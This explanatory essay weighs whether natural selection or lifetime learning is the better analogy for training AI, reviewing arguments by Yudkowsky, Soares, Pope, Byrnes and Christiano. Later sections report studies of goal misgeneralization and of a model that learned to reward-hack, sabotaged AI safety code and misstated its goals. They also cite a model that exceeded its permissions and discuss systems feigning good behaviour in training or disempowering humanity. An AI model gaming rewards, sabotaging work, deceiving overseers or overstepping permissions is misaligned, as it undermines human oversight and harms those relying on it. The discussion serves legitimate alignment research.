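Sperm banks pay their donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book. If men wanted to spread their genes, the banks could charge them instead, because a man with two children who fathered another hundred by donation would have 51 times as many offspring without having to raise the extra hundred. Yudkowsky and Soares add that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

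Not every man could gain so much, because demand for donated sperm is limited and many countries cap the number of families one donor can help. But the test concerns what men want, and limited places should make keen applicants compete harder. Payment to egg donors is weaker evidence, because donating eggs requires injections and a medical procedure, so even a woman who wanted many genetic descendants might ask for compensation.

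Cannell replies that some men do go to great lengths to donate sperm, unpaid or even at the risk of prison. TekhneMakre agrees that such men probably count as pursuing fitness, but thinks there are very few of them. Their rarity is what we would expect if most men want to bring up children they know and love, and have little interest in their genes as such.

Soares proposes a more extreme test. Suppose someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that will spread your genes as effectively as possible. A person who cared only about genetic fitness would accept, but almost everyone would refuse. Their refusal may show only that they want to live, since people would refuse nearly any offer that required their death. In a better version, you stay alive, and a clinic offers to create a thousand children from your cells, at no cost to you, and place them with loving families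 you would never meet. Many people would find this offer disturbing, and few would consider it the best news of their lives.

Soares also asks whether parents would object if their children gave up their genomes and went on living in silicon. Some would, but probably because they worried that the children were no longer conscious or no longer themselves. If they were sure on both points, most of them would care little about the loss of DNA.

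Cannell considers such tests irrelevant because someone who chooses not to reproduce and someone who dies young have failed equally in evolutionary terms. He adds that a brain running on 20 watts could never calculate its genetic fitness, so the best possible design is a set of rough substitutes. Samuelson and Swinkels's model supports this for people who know little. It does not explain the sperm bank example, because people can easily see that a hundred children are more than two.

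The tests show that people don't pursue genetic fitness as such, but they could still want children very much. The science writer Robert Wright thinks, as Charles Galton Darwin did, that selection gave people no overwhelming wish for children before they have any. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes Wright in a 2010 Econlib post and disagrees. He says that most women and a majority of men admit to some degree of "baby fever", and that in the Bible God promises Abraham as many descendants as there are stars in the sky.

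God's promise to Abraham of many descendants is good evidence that people admired large families long before Darwin. But God also promises that those descendants will take their enemies' cities, so part of the appeal was power. One of Caplan's readers suggested that a warlike tribe may want to be large while each member would rather have others raise the children. Another asked why so many people use contraception if they long for hordes of children. This is probably because most people want a few children, but also want sleep, money and time with the children they already have.

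### If selection restores the wish for children

Jason Collins commented under Caplan's post that people with baby fever will eventually become the majority if the tendency is heritable. If he is right, whether most people have it at a given time depends on how recently contraception arrived.

Low birth rates therefore don't prove that minds permanently escape the process that shaped them. Low fertility may be temporary, ending as people who want children become a larger share of the population. It will last only if selection on the wish for children is weaker than Collins believes, or if culture keeps counteracting that selection. The evidence described earlier leaves both outcomes possible.

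A return to large families would not mean that people were pursuing fitness. Charles Galton Darwin expected the new instinct to feel like a wish for another child, which people could satisfy without passing on their genes. A couple who longed for a baby might be delighted with one from a donated embryo that carried none of their genes. If robot infants became convincing enough, some people might prefer them. Selection would then favour people who disliked donated embryos or found the robots repellent, until another invention satisfied the wish in a different way. Each round of selection would change a particular want but leave people as indifferent to their genes as before.

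TekhneMakre thinks selection would eventually produce people who deliberately pursue genetic fitness, and may already be doing so. Samuelson and Swinkels's result gives one reason to agree, since people who understood the world perfectly would do best by wanting only descendants. But nobody does, and as long as people make mistakes in close decisions, selection will usually favour wanting some other things too.

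Even a temporary departure may be enough to support the AI argument. Selection corrects a desire only after many people who have it leave few descendants, and a capable AI system with the wrong goal could do irreversible harm long before any similar correction took effect.

People might also end genetic selection before it restores anything. TekhneMakre hopes they will, and counts such hopes as evidence that humans have departed from what evolution selected for. Cannell answers that only the historical record counts, and that predictions of a future departure assume what they are meant to prove. Present intentions are part of that record, but few people share this one, so it is poor evidence of what humanity as a whole will do. If most people eventually moved their minds onto computers and stopped having biological children, the measures of success would give opposite results, because there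 might be a trillion people with human memories and a human sense of humor but no copies of human genes.

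## Whether training an AI resembles evolution

Human history is evidence about AI only if AI systems acquire their goals in roughly the way people did. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system to natural selection. Their critics think training is more like one person's development from birth to adulthood, so predictions about what a trained system will care about should be based on how people come to care about things during that time.

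### How gradient descent works

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It does this by arithmetic on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Gradient descent then calculates whether increasing each weight slightly would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

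Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. If w is 1 and the input is 2, the model outputs 2. If the right answer is 6 and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. A step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8, to 1.8. The model then outputs 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. After more steps, w settles close to 3.

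Large language models have billions of weights and train on trillions of words. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever earned a higher reward, such as a good rating from a person or a passed test. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed.

Selection changes a population in a similar way. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that under a handful of assumptions the expected change in any trait follows the slope of fitness. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, shows why, since it can be rewritten as

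**R = Var(g) × (slope of relative fitness on the trait)**

Gradient descent changes a weight by the step size times the slope of the loss, with the sign reversed. In selection, genetic variance plays the role of the step size. Buckman considers calculating the slope directly a vastly more efficient way to make the same kind of change. But most of the dispute is about whether the genes that selection changes are like the weights that training changes.

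### Two ways to match the parts

In Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison, gradient descent corresponds to evolution and the weights correspond to the genome. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes matches the parts differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In his example of a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers wrote to build and train the player, lifetime learning to training, and an adult to the finished player. Evolution corresponds to the engineers' work of improving the code.

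| Human case | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent | Engineers' search for better network designs and training methods |
| Genome | The model's weights | The code for the network and its training, including the reward |
| Lifetime learning | What the model picks up within one conversation or task | Gradient descent |
| An adult's knowledge and wants | What the model knows and pursues during that task | The knowledge and goals stored in the trained weights |

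Byrnes sets three conditions for the evolution comparison to hold for AGI. An automated search must produce the system, do most of the design work, and leave a system that can learn and think after the search stops. Human brains meet all three, since people can master a new subject without further evolution. Byrnes expects AGI to miss at least one. Automated search suits programs that need little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms suit it less well because their principles are simple and a single run can take weeks on a supercomputer.

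Language models blur this distinction. A model can correctly use an invented word introduced in its prompt, although its weights have not changed. Buckman treats this kind of learning as the counterpart of human learning, which leaves gradient descent as the counterpart of evolution. But models learn most things, such as French or the rules of chess, during training, and people learn these during their lives rather than inheriting them. In this respect, training today's models is more like a person's lifetime learning than like evolution, though people keep learning as adults and a model with fixed weights mostly does not.

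### What each comparison predicts about goals

If training resembles evolution, a trained system will want things that went along with high scores in training, as people evolved to want sugar. It will not necessarily care about the scores or about what its designers intended. For example, a model trained on users' ratings might come to want approval, and a more capable successor might find ways to get approval that its designers would hate. The comparison does not predict which of these things a system will want, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard that unpredictability as part of the danger.

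If training an AI resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution, the system's wants should stay closer to what its trainers rewarded. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope calls lifetime learning a much more informative comparison. Someone who grew up with a much-loved dog rarely wants a world without dogs, and Pope doubts that gaining great power would change their mind. Lifetime learning also provides more evidence, because billions of people have grown up with different genes and experiences, whereas human minds evolved only once, under conditions that are now hard to reconstruct. Some of the differences between people seem to matter surprisingly little. For example, blind people get none of the rewards that depend on sight, yet they show no sign of caring less about others.

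Under the lifetime comparison, a trained system might still want something other than its reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family, so they don't simply want whatever their brains reward. A similar mismatch in a trained system would be welcome if the reward was flawed, but dangerous if the system wanted something worse.

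A goal can therefore go wrong in two ways. The reward may fail to measure what the designers intend, and the system may learn a goal other than the reward. The taste for sugar illustrates the first problem even when training is compared to learning within a lifetime, because sugar is still rewarding after the conditions that made this useful have changed. Similarly, a reward that engineers write for today's tasks could work badly once a system has more options.

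Byrnes expects very difficult problems in matching an AGI's goals to its designers' goals, however people build it. He says he has no idea which way of building it would be safer, and he does not claim that his comparison shows AI will be safe.

### Why genes are a poor match for weights

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes, and has to specify the whole body. It can make sugar taste good, but it cannot attach a feeling to an idea that someone will learn at school. Selection changes genes, and genes shape the brain's rewards and ways of learning, which produce a person's wants only in combination with experience.

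Pope argues that evolution therefore had almost no chance of making people care about genetic fitness. Selection needs variation, the first of Lewontin's conditions, and nobody in the Stone Age had the concept of genetic fitness, so nobody could value it more than anyone else did. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, makes the same point about individual brains. He argues that a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. A child who gets a lollipop was probably thinking about lollipops and can come to value them, but a person who never thinks about genetic fitness cannot come to value it.

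Language models differ from Stone Age people in this respect, because their training text is full of ideas such as honesty and human welfare. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a forum post responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness. Reinforcement learning can therefore act on concepts the model already has.

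Gradient descent also changes the system that produces the behavior. If a model gives a rude answer in training, the update alters the weights that produced it. Having fewer children doesn't change a rude person's brain. It slightly changes the mix of genes the next generation inherits, and each child still has to learn manners from the beginning.

Pope adds that a child born today learns from modern surroundings, including packaged biscuits and contraception, so modern people are not ancient people in a new environment. He compares this to training a fresh copy of a system on new data rather than training a system in one setting and using it in another. This is right about what people learn, but the brain's reward for sweetness carried over from the old setting. The closest parallel in AI would be a firm that keeps training new models with the same automated grader after its models have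 become good enough to find the grader's mistakes.

Developers can correct such mistakes, whereas human evolution had no one to notice that our ancestors liked sugar for its taste and change their diet to correct that. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, another reply from 2023, Pope stresses that developers choose both the training data and what to reward. They can add situations where the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different actions, inspect what the model does, and train it again.

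### Whether abilities will jump

Soares's "sharp left turn", described earlier, also relies on the comparison with evolution to predict that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outpace its good behaviour. Pope traces the sudden jump in human abilities to a cause that he thinks AI development lacks. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes more than 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection makes only one. Before culture, nearly everything an animal had learned disappeared when it died. Once people could teach their children, passing on even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned would have let culture accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes did.

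AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. They already use most of their computing power to train large models, and relatively little to search for better training methods. Pope cites a method for teaching networks how to learn, in which an inner stage of learning took 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer stage. Later researchers got about the same results with almost none of the inner stage.

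Pope's explanation is probably incomplete. Chimpanzees also learn tool use from their mothers, so human brains must have differed in some way that let knowledge accumulate much further. But his main point holds, because a jump caused by the start of cultural learning is weak evidence for a jump in systems that already learn from most of the written record.

He accepts that progress could still accelerate sharply if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expects the change to be less abrupt than it was for humans. He also expects most methods for controlling current models to work on later ones. For instance, training on human ratings should still work after developers find a better balance between model size and data. However, a new design that looks up documents while it works might disrupt the settings and make the model harder to analyse. Both examples involve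 gradual change, so they offer limited reassurance about a much more capable system.

### Replies from Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs from natural selection in important ways, but they argue that the differences make friendly AI less likely. In their account, our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. The genome was too small to encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so a simple way for evolution to produce people who looked like good friends was to produce people who were good friends.

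A model's weights can hold far more information. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than 1,000 times as much as the genome. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in the weights that make a model seem friendly without giving it any concern for people.

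This argument depends on how strongly gradient descent favours simple solutions. Some researchers think networks generalise well because far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede some bias toward simplicity but consider it much weaker than natural selection's. Even a strong bias would not settle the matter, because "be honest" and "say what the person checking wants to hear" are both simple rules, and they earn the same reward if the checkers are always right in training.

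Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that understanding a value leads to holding it. A model can learn to predict what kind people say without becoming kind, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk. Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky on much else but makes a similar point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks training gives a system an accurate picture of the world, including the consequences of its own actions, more reliably than it makes the system habitually nice. Our ancestors didn't value genetic fitness partly because they had no concept of it. A model can have the concept of human welfare, but developers still have to get the model to pursue it.

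Yudkowsky and Soares argue that copying the conditions of human evolution would not help much in making an AI kind. Biologists don't fully know why people became capable of friendship, and a second run of evolution from jellyfish onwards would probably end differently. Most animals did not become like us, though they also evolved under natural selection. This is a good argument against raising AI systems in simulated tribes, but few developers propose that. It is a weaker argument against training on human writing, which does not need to repeat the events that first made people kind.

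These objections don't refute the modest form of the evolution argument, because it uses human history only to show that a mind can want something other than what it was selected for. Pope rejects even this use, arguing that if we know what caused the human case and know that the cause is missing from AI development, we should stop citing evolution, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because people often understand past cases well, and those cases seldom match new ones exactly.

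Pope's standard works well for the jump in abilities, where he names a specific cause and explains why AI developers would not reproduce it. It works less well for goals, because one likely cause is common to both processes. Natural selection and gradient descent both respond to results, so neither can directly distinguish two motives that have led to the same behaviour in every situation so far. However, one example can only show that an outcome is possible. Estimating its probability requires a count of the cases in which it could have occurred.

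### Breeding for friendliness

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He says the breeding analogy supports "a different and much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's. In his view, people bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not fail until abilities were far beyond today's.

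The second part of the thought experiment depends on gradual progress, with each generation of breeders judging people only slightly more capable than themselves. Christiano expects developers to keep training AI systems as the systems become more intelligent. Yudkowsky expects a drastic change between the systems developers can study safely and the ones that matter most. If Yudkowsky is right, careful breeding before that change would offer much less protection.

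Dogs are an obvious test of the comparison between selective breeding and AI training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* reports that dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and respond strongly to human faces. But the post expresses doubt that a superintelligent dog would be safe. Such a dog might prefer owners who played more and never went to work, and replace us with them.

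Gradient descent has some advantages over dog breeding. Developers can use it to give a model a detailed idea of what people want from a companion, which breeders can't do with a dog. Developers also choose what to reward, while parents control only some of what a child finds rewarding. For example, a child may enjoy humiliating a classmate even if the parents strongly disapprove.

Defenders of the evolution comparison reply that selection for hiding from deer left tigers bright orange to human eyes, because deer can hardly tell orange from green. Training may similarly leave strange features in an AI wherever developers don't measure. Pugs are a less worrying example, because breeders can hear that a pug has trouble breathing and could breed for a longer muzzle. The tiger's colour is a better warning because deer could not have noticed it, however closely they looked.

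Breeding is also a poor guide to AI systems that understand they are being trained, since a puppy does not know that a breeder is judging its temperament. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that sufficiently capable systems with many different motives would perform well in training to preserve their influence. He also thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. His breeding example is therefore an objection to Yudkowsky's confidence, not a prediction that things will go well.

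### Evidence from trained models

A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* thinks that lifetime learning resembles AI training more closely than evolution does, but that experiments on language models are more relevant than either. Such experiments can show how often training goes wrong and whether developers can fix it.

The first clear demonstrations used small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game that rewards it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. They had trained where keys were scarce, and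 when keys became plentiful they collected more than they could use, much as people overeat when food is plentiful.

A second group, at DeepMind, trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and kept losing points.

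These agents had fixed weights and met new conditions, which Pope says is not what happened in human evolution. They therefore establish the existence proof without any appeal to evolution. But the CoinRun results also support the critics. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, so designers who know which two goals a system might confuse can often separate them with little effort. The agents also had no concept of what their designers wanted, so they are weak evidence about models that do.

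Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is closer to current practice. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing it. The researchers gave a language model information about such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to them. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning included pretending to have better goals than it did.

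Much of this fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account. The developers wanted working code but rewarded the model for passing tests, and it acquired harmful tendencies that nobody had rewarded. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own, which developers who checked only the chats would have missed. The study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them.

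The remedies fit the comparison with learning over a lifetime better than the comparison with evolution. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The same behaviour and reward thus produced different tendencies, depending on how the instructions described the behaviour. Similarly, a child who learns to bluff at poker doesn't usually become a liar. Natural selection has no equivalent of telling the learner that a behaviour is acceptable.

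Someone reasoning from human learning would not have predicted the whole result, though. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* observes that people's personalities rarely change so much because of a few recent rewards. For example, a student who cheats on coding tests does not normally start sabotaging safety research.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research) had mitigated ten alignment failures. This supports the claim that developers can correct what selection could not, since evolution involved no comparable way to study mistakes. But mitigating a failure may leave some of it in place, and somebody has to detect a failure before any researcher can work on it. Ten successes on known problems are therefore little evidence about problems that nobody has detected.

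In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Critics of the evolution comparison can point out that the developer inspected the model, found the fault and withheld the release, though Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a leading developer had still not trained the model to respect those limits. It is unclear from the reported result whether the model had acquired a goal that conflicted with its instructions or had misjudged how far its permission extended. The evolution analogy is mainly about conflicting goals, so the shelving is stronger evidence that training remains unreliable than that it fails in the way human evolution did.
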